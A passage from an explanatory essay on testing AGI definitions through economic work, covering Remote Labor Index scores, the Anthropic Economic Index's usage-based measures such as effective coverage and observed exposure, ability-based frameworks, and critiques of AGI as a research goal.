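| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July figures match the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* as it stood on 23 July 2026. Some reports give Fable 5 a slightly higher score, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), which put it at 16.1% in early July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the team had evaluated only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Thirty-five successes out of 218 make 16.1%, and if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% fits 38 successes out of 240, so the team probably tested the rest afterward.

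*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November scores, which come from comparisons that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2. The best system scored more than 16 times as high as Manus had about 13 months earlier.

With only six successes, Manus could easily have scored between about 1% and 5% on another sample of similar projects, so the order of the 2025 systems means very little. Chance can't explain the rise to 99 successes. Hinchcliffe estimates that the score has historically doubled roughly every three months, but warns against projecting that pace forward. One more doubling would bring the score to 83%, and a second would exceed 100%.

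In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat professionals in 74% of GDPval comparisons, while the best system on the Remote Labor Index completed 4% of the projects. Someone could conclude from GDPval that AI had reached parity with professionals on the sampled tasks, or from the index's whole projects that automation had hardly started. By November the gap was smaller, but Fable 5.2 would still have to complete another 22 projects to pass half of the index's total.

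### Better models and a better set-up

Some of the rise in scores may come from improvements to the agents' setup. In the first tests, sessions ended after an hour by default, although the median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents' computers also had little relevant software installed. One scaffold used Linux, which doesn't run Photoshop and other common professional programs, so agents had to use less capable alternatives. Another scaffold pushed models to make videos with Google's Veo 3, so the videos had that tool's weaknesses, such as inaccurate text.

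The choice of scaffold already affected results in 2025. GPT-5 completed four projects using typed commands but only two using a graphical desktop.

The researchers then extended the time limit considerably and installed more software. Even with these changes, Claude Opus 4.5 completed only nine projects, which suggests that the poor set-up wasn't the main reason for the earlier low scores.

For the summer 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding agents, and added a tool for operating graphical programs. Each agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor when the project needed one, and up to 24 hours to finish.

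The Center also added a critic agent. After the first agent produces a version, the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work, and the cycle repeats until the critic finds no more problems or the budget runs out. This directly targets the weakness that Mazeika and colleagues identified in 2025. It resembles the prompt that got GPT-5 to inspect its own documents in GDPval, except that a separate agent does the inspecting. No person intervenes, so the system as a whole still works autonomously.

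The Center's chart compares the new scores with those that older models got in older set-ups, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from better models and how much from better conditions. Retesting Opus 4.6 under the new conditions would help. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 is fairer, because the Center tested both in the same scaffold. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects, but it had a larger budget to cover its higher prices. The jump to 41.3% in November raises the same problem unless the set-up was the same as in July.

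It makes sense to use the best set-up available when testing whether AI can do the work now, but changing the set-up between rounds makes it harder to measure how fast AI is improving.

### Longer projects weren't harder

AI researchers often summarise a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. But when the Center grouped the index's projects by human working time, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

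This is a problem for the argument about the ten-step project. If mistakes accumulate from step to step, a 100-hour project should fail far more often than a two-hour one. Hours may be a bad measure of the number of difficult steps. Brand and Burnham looked at the published projects and thought that much of the time went on fiddly details. For example, a 3D model of some earbuds with five short animations took 60 hours, and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" took 30. The Center observes that current models can do in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. The critic agent may also catch mistakes before they accumulate.

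GDPval showed the opposite pattern in 2025: win rates fell as tasks got longer. Its tasks are mostly research and writing, and length may be a better guide to difficulty when tasks are similar. The index mixes music, architecture and animation, so the type of work could easily matter more than how long it takes.

The evidence is still thin. GPT-5.5 had only 15 successes and Opus 4.8 had 20, so grouping them by length leaves just a few in each group. Fable 5.2's 99 successes would allow a much better test.

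If the finding holds, project length does not explain the index's low scores. In February 2026 Brand and Burnham attributed them to length and to models' general weakness with images, sound and video. That weakness and the strict acceptance bar would then explain more of the low scores. A low score would also be weaker evidence that AI fails at whole projects in general, since the same models might do much better on equally long projects made up of text and spreadsheets.

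### Acceptance without a client

Evaluators judge the AI's work as they imagine a reasonable client would, but nobody is paying for it. They also have a professional's version to compare it with, which a real client normally wouldn't have. The index may therefore be stricter than the market. A small business might take a plainer logo than a professional would draw if it cost almost nothing.

Employers can also be stricter than the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2, which had completed 41.3% of the freelance projects.

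As in GDPval, the agents hand in their work only once. Their instructions also forbid questions, so they can't show the client an early version of the ring and learn that the prongs look wrong.

The automation rate gives no credit for work that is nearly good enough. An animation with one bad scene scores zero, the same as no work at all, although the client could pay somebody to redo the scene and still save most of the cost. Elo scores reflect the difference, but they don't translate into a share of work done. In 2025, Scale AI itself expected AI's immediate effect to be helping people with their work, which the automation rate doesn't measure.

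## View three: count the work people already hand to AI

On this view, the millions of decisions people make to give AI their own work are better evidence of what it can do than a staged test. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have experts grade output that nobody is waiting to use, while records of AI use come from people who wanted the result. Suppose an accountant gives an AI system the same reconciliation every month. She spends her own time on it, and perhaps her own money, and she would stop if the output were useless. She also brings real, incomplete files and can ask for changes when the first attempt is wrong.

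The records also cover more kinds of work than the benchmarks do. Researchers chose GDPval's 1,320 tasks and the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects, while users chose the more than 3,000 different work tasks that Anthropic (2026) found in one week of Claude chats from November 2025. Business spending supports the same case. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that the tasks companies most often send to Claude tend to cost more to run than the rarer ones. Companies that repeatedly pay for expensive requests presumably find the results useful.

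Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval partly because use of AI lags behind its ability. A supporter of usage data can accept that, since if the lag makes usage figures too low, a high figure is even more convincing.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in early 2025, uses such records to calculate shares of occupations and tasks. Anthropic built it to track AI's effects on the economy, so it has no threshold for AGI.

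### From a conversation to an occupation

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic method. It starts with conversations, such as one in which somebody pastes a Python script into Claude and asks for help with an error message.

1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations. The first analysis of tasks used a million from Claude.ai, the chat website. Later reports added a million records from the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Each API record is one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session.
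2. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it. To protect users' privacy, researchers see only totals and descriptions of groups, and the software drops any group that is too small.
3. The model matches the conversation to a task in O\*NET. The database has nearly 20,000 tasks, so the model works down a tree from broad groups to a single task. The Python question might end up under modifying software to correct errors.
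4. The model labels the conversation as automated or augmented use.
5. The researchers count a task as used if at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts match it. They then calculate what share of each occupation's tasks people use Claude for.

In automated use, the person hands the task over to Claude. They may give an instruction and take the result, or, like the Python user, keep passing error messages back until the script runs. In augmented use, the person and Claude work on the task together. The person may revise a draft with Claude over several turns, ask for an explanation, or have Claude check something they wrote.

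A task can count as used when hardly anyone uses Claude for it, because fifteen conversations in a million, or 0.0015% of the sample, are enough. In an example from Handa and colleagues, Claude was used for a quarter of physical therapists' tasks, including research and patient education but not hands-on treatment. The users may not have been physical therapists at all, because a patient asking about exercises could match the same task.

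The cutoff can matter a lot. When Anthropic estimated how much Claude might add to US productivity growth, it counted only tasks that appeared in at least 200 of the million conversations and got 1.8 percentage points a year. Counting every task that appeared in at least 15 would have given about 5 points.

### How much of the work people use it for

| Data from | Occupations with use in at least a quarter of tasks | Coding and mathematical share of chats | Ten most common tasks' share of chats | Automated share of chats | Automated share of API records |
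|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 36% | 37% | 21% | 41% | – |
| August 2025 | – | 36% | 23% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 49% (running total) | 34% | 24% | 45% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 49% (running total) | 35% | 19% | – | much lower |

(The first row includes some data from December 2024. Handa and colleagues originally gave its automated share as 43%. The later figure of 41% leaves a few conversations unclassified.)

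Few occupations had Claude use in most of their tasks. Handa and colleagues found use in at least a tenth of the tasks in 57% of occupations, at least a quarter in 36% (the figure in the first row), at least half in 11%, and at least three-quarters in 4%. If every occupation were at the bottom of its band, the average occupation would have had some use in about 15% of its tasks, and if every one were at the top, in about 31%. Even by this lenient count, people were far from using Claude for most tasks in early 2025.

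The rise to 49% comes partly from how the tasks are counted. The 36% came from one sample, while the 49% includes every task that passed the cutoff in any report so far. A running total can't fall, and it would probably rise even if nobody's habits changed, because each new sample includes some rare tasks that earlier ones missed. *Learning curves*, Anthropic's March report (2026), found that the February data barely changed the total, since almost all the tasks had appeared before.

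Coding is the most common use in the records. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations make up about a third of chats, although only about 4% of US workers hold those jobs. In November 2025, one task, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of chats and a tenth of API records.

Chats became less concentrated in February, but this doesn't mean AI had spread to more paid work. Some coding had moved from the chat website to the API, largely through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Personal use also rose from 35% to 42% of chats, as newer users asked about things like sports results and home maintenance. Work accounted for only 46% of chats in November.

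### When the classifier changes

In August 2025, automated use overtook augmented use in chats for the first time. The lead was only about two points, and it depended on which model labelled the conversations. Anthropic had switched from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 for the labelling. When Appel and colleagues ran both models on the August conversations, Sonnet 3.7 classified 45% as automated and Sonnet 4 classified 49%.

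Anthropic changed the labelling model again for the November data, to Sonnet 4.5, and the automated share fell by four points. Anthropic describes the effect of such changes as modest. The share of conversations in which people gave an instruction and took the result fell by more, from 39% to 32%, so at least some of the decline is probably real. But if automated use passing augmented use had counted as a new level, AI would have reached that level in August and lost it in November, possibly because of the labelling. Augmented use then rose from 52% to 53% in February, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

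Automated use in the API figures fell sharply in February, just as coding agents were taking on more of the traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and the index counts each one as a separate task. PPC Land attributes the fall to this kind of change in classification. If that is right, a shift toward more independent agents can lower the measured share of automated use.

Anthropic changed the method again for its June 2026 report. It now samples continuously instead of one week at a time, and it combines chats with sessions in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. The report doesn't update the share of occupations. These changes make it hard to draw a single trend line from the first report to the latest one.

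### The economic primitives

Until January 2026 the index recorded what people used Claude for, but not whether it worked. Anthropic then added what it calls economic primitives, which are simple measures that Claude produces by answering more questions about each transcript. They cover five things:

- how complex the task is, including how long a person would need without AI;
- the skills involved, such as how much education someone would need to understand the request and the reply;
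- whether the purpose is work, coursework or personal;
- how much autonomy the user gives Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5;
- whether Claude completed the task successfully.

A task can be automated without requiring much autonomy. If someone asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French and accepts the result, the use is automated, but Claude makes few decisions. A high automated share could therefore consist of small, closely specified jobs, which would be weak evidence of the "highly autonomous" systems described in OpenAI's Charter.

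The June report shows that the product also affects autonomy. A typical blog post took 13 exchanges in chat or Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. Across all outputs, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy. A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, so people seem to delegate more when the software makes it easy.

In November 2025, Claude rated its own work successful in 67% of chats and 49% of API records. About three-quarters of the API records were automated, but at most 49% were both automated and successful. The lower API score may somewhat understate the model's ability, because a chat user can correct a bad first answer, while each API record contains only one exchange.

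The success rate also fell as tasks got longer. In the API data, it dropped from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for those of five hours or more. The fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. For chats, Anthropic had to extrapolate to about 19 hours to reach 50%.

These figures look like the time horizons that METR and others measure with fixed sets of tasks, but users choose which tasks to bring to Claude. People who expect it to fail at something may not bother to ask, which raises the success rate. When a better model comes out, they may try harder tasks, which lowers it. The success rate could therefore stay flat for years while the models improved a great deal.

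### Effective coverage

With success rates, Anthropic could replace its simple count of tasks with an estimate of how much of a worker's day Claude could do. It calls this effective AI coverage. For each task *i* in an occupation, let *fᵢ* be how often the worker does it, *tᵢ* how many hours it takes each time, and *sᵢ* Claude's success rate, which is zero if the task doesn't appear in the usage data. Then

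effective coverage = Σ *fᵢ* · *tᵢ* · *sᵢ* / Σ *fᵢ* · *tᵢ*

The fraction is the hours of work that Claude would complete successfully divided by the worker's total hours. The frequencies come from O\*NET's surveys of workers, and the hours are Anthropic's own estimates.

Data entry keyers have nine tasks in O\*NET, and only two appear in the Claude data. A simple count gives 2/9, or 22%. But one of the two is reading source documents and entering the data, which takes up most of the job, and Claude has a high success rate at it. Suppose a 40-hour week looks like this:

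| Task | Hours a week | Claude's success rate | Hours covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data from source documents | 28 | 80% | 22.4 |
| The other task in the usage data | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| The remaining seven tasks | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 40 | | 23.6 |

With these illustrative numbers, effective coverage is 23.6/40, or 59%. If a level required AI to do more than half of the job, data entry would fail by task count but pass by effective coverage.

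The adjustment can also lower an occupation's score. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but not their most time-consuming one, hands-on research with laboratory equipment. If the covered tasks took 12 hours of a 40-hour week and Claude succeeded at 70% of them, effective coverage would be 21%. Anthropic found that occupations with nearly complete task coverage generally scored lower on the new measure.

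Unlike the general formula for a task-share test, effective coverage sets no minimum success rate. A task with an 80% success rate gets 80% of the credit. An employer who would hand over only tasks that Claude gets right at least 90% of the time would give the data entry keyer's job a score of zero.

### Half credit for working together

In March 2026 Anthropic published another measure, observed exposure, which considers both what people use Claude for and how they use it. A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Anthropic gives automated use full weight and augmented use half. It then averages across tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it.

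Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers scored 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, scored zero because their tasks hardly appeared in the data.

Counting augmented use at half weight is a reasonable compromise, but a different weight could change the result a lot. Suppose workers in some occupation spend 60% of their time on tasks that people do with Claude, always as augmented use. The occupation's observed exposure is 30%. It would be 60% if augmented use counted in full, and zero if it didn't count at all. Full weight might suit a test for a system that assists with most work, but OpenAI's "highly autonomous" seems to require a weight closer to zero.

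### Usage and ability on the same tasks

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's conversations, so Somerstep, Guha and colleagues tried to reproduce the method with public data in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026). They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from people given free access to ChatGPT. After they removed duplicates, non-English chats and chats unrelated to work, about 790,000 conversations remained. A model summarised each request, a search found the three most similar O\*NET tasks, and a second model kept only the tasks that actually overlapped with the request.

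They found AI use in at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations, compared with Handa and colleagues' 4%. The arts ranked above computing. The two studies differ in their users, matching methods and cutoffs, and many of the WildChat conversations involved old models such as GPT-3.5. The gap therefore shows how much the result depends on whose conversations the researchers count, not that Anthropic's figure is wrong.

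Somerstep and colleagues also tested what an agent could do on O\*NET tasks. Such testing addresses the biggest weakness of usage data, because it can reveal ability that people aren't using. They chose nine occupations that were common in their index and had a model write almost 5,000 workplace scenarios based on 130 tasks. In one scenario, a human resources specialist needs to arrange a programming test for an employee. The agent has to find the employee in the staff system, check how much leave she has, write a question, build the quiz, schedule the exam and send back a link.

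The agent, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, got about 60% of the required software calls right. It scored 4.08 out of 5 for following the right overall steps and 3.7 for staying consistent with the information the software returned. It usually chose the right steps but often got details wrong. When a simulated user helped, the agent completed more of the steps but made more mistakes in individual calls. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that the agent could carry out a larger share of the scenarios than people's recorded use suggests.

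That conclusion rests on a very artificial test. Kimi K2.5 wrote the scenarios, performed the tasks, and simulated both the software and the user, and a language model graded the results. No professional did the same work for comparison. The researchers argue that O\*NET tasks avoid the ambiguity of custom-made ones like GDPval's, but someone still has to turn a one-line task description into a specific assignment, and here a model did that instead of an experienced worker.

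### Who judges success, and who supervises

The accountant would know if her reconciliation was wrong, but for the index, Claude has to judge success from the transcript. Anthropic compared its classifiers' answers with a human researcher's on a small set of chats where users had given feedback. For API data, it used internal and synthetic examples. Anthropic describes the measures as directionally accurate, meaning that we can probably use them to tell a harder group of tasks from an easier one. They are not precise enough to decide whether an occupation has 48% or 52% coverage.

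In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, three outside research groups used the same classification software. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will give an answer even when it has little evidence. For example, when asked how someone feels about running, Claude might answer that a person asking for book recommendations dislikes running. Claude could also misjudge whether a task succeeded, since many chats end before the user has tried the result.

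More encouragingly, METR found in the pilot that Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take correlated with the times developers had recorded in an earlier study. This outside evidence supports the estimates of hours in effective coverage more than it supports the success rates.

The records also miss most of the supervision. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that users may edit or check Claude's work after leaving the chat, so some use that looks automated is really augmented. Researchers at Stanford University, who also took part in the pilot, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced. Checking can take a lot of time. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) identify human attention as the bottleneck for agents' output at the company. The accountant's monthly use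 of Claude is good evidence that it saves her some effort, but she may still be doing the work that makes the result reliable.

### Work that never reaches Claude

A task may be missing from usage data because AI can't do it, or only because nobody has asked it to. Anthropic's example is authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies. A language model could in theory speed this up, but Anthropic hadn't seen anyone use Claude for it. The reason could be legal limits, incompatible software or a need for human checks. For computer and mathematical occupations, observed exposure was 33%, while ratings from 2023 suggested that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks. The gap doesn't directly measure unused ability, because the ratings are judgements about speed, not tests of whether AI can do the work alone.

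In a survey linked to the June report, about 9,700 Claude users estimated what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. Claude users who answer surveys are probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues, and about 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics. But respondents also know about parts of their jobs that never appear in Claude transcripts, including work they give to other companies' models.

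Heavy use of AI for a task shows that people find it helpful with some of that task, but the usage figures are not a reliable minimum for what AI can do. The index can overstate ability because effective coverage applies the success rate from the cases people chose to bring to Claude to all the hours workers spend on that task, and the cases they kept for themselves may be harder.

The records also don't show whether AI can "outperform" anyone. They don't include a professional's version of the same work for comparison, and a person may accept a worse report than a professional would write because it takes two minutes. Usage data are better suited to testing a level defined by delegation, such as people handing over half of their working hours. Even then, the share of Claude conversations that are automated wouldn't be the right measure, because if every conversation were automated and successful,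 Claude might still be doing 1% of the economy's work. To measure the share of work that people hand over, researchers would also need to count the hours people work without AI and the work they give to other companies' models.

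## View four: economic tasks are the wrong measure

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the usage records all measure work. Some researchers think work is the wrong thing to measure, because a machine could do a great deal of valuable work without much intelligence. Others object to the word "valuable", or to having AGI as a research goal. People who make one of these objections often reject another.

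### Work without intelligence

*AGI Defined*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that OpenAI's definition would have described the internal combustion engine in the early 1900s, when about 70% of the world's work was in agriculture. That is slightly unfair, since the definition requires a system to be "highly autonomous", which rules out a tractor that needs a driver. But suppose a machine in 1900 could run any farm by itself and do nothing else. It could have done most of the world's work, yet few people would call it generally intelligent. In a rich country today, where few people farm, the same machine could do only a few per cent of the work.

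Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors point out in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars in value without being generally intelligent. They were responding to reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that could earn $100 billion in profit. The iPhone is a good counterexample to that definition but a weaker one to a task-share test, because it earns large profits without doing most people's jobs.

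Aguilera Briones points out that a system can displace workers because it is cheap, even if it doesn't match their thinking, and that a system can match human thinking in areas with no labour market.

### Testing abilities one at a time

If intelligence is what matters, one alternative is to test AI systems the way psychologists test people. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

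| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a dropped glass bottle | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a list of digits | 2 | 4 |
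| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story or an earlier event | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly finding the largest of several numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The project's website gives scores only for these two models, and GPT-5 is now several generations old.

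Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a choice. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, GPT-5 would score 66%. If the three kinds of memory counted double instead, it would score 50%. But because the threshold is 100%, a system must get full marks on everything, so the weights can't affect whether it qualifies as AGI. They can affect the result of a task-share test with a threshold of "most", since a system can pass by doing well on whatever carries the most weight.

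The total score can still mislead people about how close a system is to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on storing long-term memories, which would leave it seriously impaired. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

This approach also has a grading problem. It specifies tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions or automatic marking. People can test a system themselves and publish their own estimates, so two graders could give the same system different scores.

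In one respect, the standard is lower than OpenAI's. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with one educated person, not with the combined skills of all educated people, so it could qualify without knowing how to audit a company or design a bathroom. They say they are not trying to predict automation. They have a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

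### A profile instead of a total

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also has ten parts but doesn't combine them into one score. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

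Testers would score a system in three steps:

1. They give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks stay private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party audits the results.
2. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education.
3. For each faculty, they work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

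Suppose a system beats 97% of people on memory and 30% on social cognition. An average would place it well above the typical person, but under this framework it has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real work.

A system that scores above the median on all ten faculties would do something few people could. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would do so (0.5¹⁰). The real share would be higher, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

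The framework is still a plan. The DeepMind researchers show profiles only for hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are particularly scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They accept that nobody has yet shown how much each faculty matters for practical work. If systems with strong profiles kept failing at ordinary jobs, that would be evidence that the list of faculties had missed something. For decisions about using AI in a particular workplace, they recommend testing it on the actual work, and they cite GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as complementary evidence.

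Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject definitions based on economic work and those based on human ability. They argue that human intelligence isn't general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who seems brilliant at chess only because other people are worse at it, and whom an ordinary computer can beat. They also say nobody could assess whether a system meets OpenAI's definition, because testers would need benchmarks for an ever-growing set of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues would instead measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. A fixed list of tasks can miss this ability, but somebody would still have to choose the new tasks, so the sampling problem would remain.

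### The argument from full automation

Defenders of the economic definition can reply that AGI matters mainly because of what it would do to people's work, so a definition based on labour substitution measures the consequence society cares about. Aguilera Briones considers this their strongest defence. It's a good reason to run task-share tests, but it doesn't show that they measure intelligence.

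Mazeika and colleagues connect the two by arguing that a system able to do all current remote work without special preparation could also take on new jobs. They think such a system would probably share many of people's general cognitive skills.

The word "all" is essential because a system that does "most" work may still be narrow. The imaginary farming machine could do 70% of the work in 1900 but none of the rest. Even a perfect score on the index wouldn't be enough, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a definition that explicitly requires AI to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills.

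The argument also leads to a testable prediction. If a system did all current remote work but needed extensive retraining for each new kind of job, Mazeika and colleagues would be wrong about its generality.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and two others co-wrote both the index paper and *A Definition of AGI*, so the two papers don't come from opposing groups. According to the index paper, *A Definition of AGI* compares AI with an educated individual, while the index compares it with a remote workforce with many specialisms. The index paper also attributes many of the agents' failures to weaknesses in the abilities that *A Definition of AGI* lists.

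The same model can still score very differently on these tests. GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten abilities, tied or beat professionals in about 39% of GDPval comparisons, and completed 1.7% of the index's projects. These percentages measure different things, so none of them should be read as how far GPT-5 had progressed towards AGI.

The two approaches could conflict most clearly over long-term memory. Current systems often make up for poor memory by keeping large amounts of text in context while they work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and predict that it will fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. A system that scored zero for memory storage but did months of ordinary office work well would be strong evidence against that prediction. It would still fall short of their definition, but an employer would have little reason to care. The index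 doesn't settle whether the prediction is right, because each project is self-contained and an agent never needs to remember the previous client.

### Whose work counts as valuable

A different objection is that "economically valuable" is a moral and political choice presented as a measurement. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, which, like health, both describes something and judges it to be good. They argue that OpenAI's wording implies that other kinds of work are less valuable. Morris and colleagues likewise want tests of AGI to include tasks with social or artistic value.

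Looking after a child is paid and counted in economic statistics when a nanny does it, but not when a parent does. GDPval chose its occupations by total pay, so it could not include the parent's unpaid work.

Suppose people in a country spend half their working hours on paid work and half on unpaid work such as childcare and cooking. An AI system can do 60% of the paid work and 10% of the unpaid work. The system can do most of the work if only paid hours are counted, but only 35% if unpaid hours are included.

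OpenAI's wording doesn't strictly require counting only paid work. Economists can estimate the value of unpaid care from what it would cost to hire someone to do it, and "economically valuable" could include it. But the tests have mostly started from paid jobs, partly because these come with wages, task lists and professionals to compare AI with.

The same objection applies to ability-based tests, because choosing a list of mental abilities instead of a list of jobs only changes which value judgement the testers make. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues review long-standing criticisms of human intelligence testing, including the charge that it is circular because psychologists validate intelligence tests against other intelligence tests. They also regard leaving out physical tasks as a value judgement, and both *A Definition of AGI* and the Levels of AGI scale leave them out.

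Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think a definition of AGI could or should be free of values. They want people to make the value choices openly, with more of the public taking part. No benchmark score could prove them wrong, because they dispute what the benchmark should contain. Testers could partly address the objection by publishing results with and without unpaid work.

### Scoring the definitions themselves

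Aguilera Briones compared definitions of AGI by how well each would let independent judges decide whether a system qualified. He sorted the definitions into families and rated one example from each family against five criteria.

| Family | Clear test | Breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear comparison group | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
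| Economic work (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human mental abilities (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Speed of learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He credits the economic definition with naming a concrete comparison group, human workers, and with covering many kinds of work, at least in intention. It is also measurable in principle, and its benchmark, human labour, changes slowly. But it leaves open most of the choices involved in designing a test, and it provides no rule for updating the list of occupations as jobs change. When he applied the families to the claim that AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI, the economic one was inconclusive because there was no evidence that AI had broadly replaced human labour.

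The comparison is somewhat uneven because the economic entry is a single sentence from a company charter, while the mental-abilities entry is a long paper with detailed tests. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index specify several of the things he found missing, such as the tasks and the required quality, so either might have earned a higher rating for clarity. He also acknowledges a limit to the "high" rating for human mental abilities, which is that a test can have clear instructions and still measure something different in a machine than in a person.

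Aguilera Briones chose the criteria and examples and did all the scoring himself. He says other people need to repeat the exercise before anyone treats the method as validated. The ratings are more useful as a list of what an economic definition still has to specify than as a ranking.

### Dropping AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers should stop organising the field around AGI, under any definition. They worry that the shared word makes people think they agree on a goal when they don't, and that the hype around it makes claims about AI harder to check.

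Blili-Hamelin and colleagues particularly criticize economic definitions of AGI, using them as an example of a "goal lottery", in which a field adopts a goal because of money or luck rather than for good scientific or social reasons. They also doubt that aiming for profit would produce the most useful products, especially for minority groups. They would prefer the field to pursue many specific goals, try several approaches to each, and involve more people in choosing the goals.

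This objection applies more to how people use task-share tests than to the tests themselves. A result such as "completed 99 of 240 freelance projects" is specific and informative even if nobody mentions AGI. The problem arises when a developer treats the score as progress towards one grand goal, as OpenAI's Tejal Patwardhan did with GDPval. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are also wary of researchers chasing top benchmark scores, which are often a poor guide to how a system performs in real use.

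They admit they can't rule out that a more careful definition could avoid these problems. A definition of AGI that made researchers' goals clearer in practice without crowding out other work would be evidence against their view. They doubt this will happen, because people usually adopt AGI as a goal to unite the field behind one vision.

Abandoning the term "AGI" is harder once it is in a contract, but OpenAI and Microsoft have made their contract depend on it less. Aguilera Briones reports that in October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that in April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. The public documents don't explain why.

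## Which tasks are sampled and how they are weighted

Two testers who agree on what an AI system can do can still report very different shares of work, because they include different kinds of work in their tests. Suppose that self-contained digital work, such as writing a report from a folder of files, accounts for 20% of all wages in an economy. Interactive digital work, such as negotiating a contract with a supplier over several calls, accounts for 40%, and physical work accounts for the other 40%.

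| Kind of work (toy example) | Share of wages | AI's pass rate | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained digital | 20% | 80% | 16 points |
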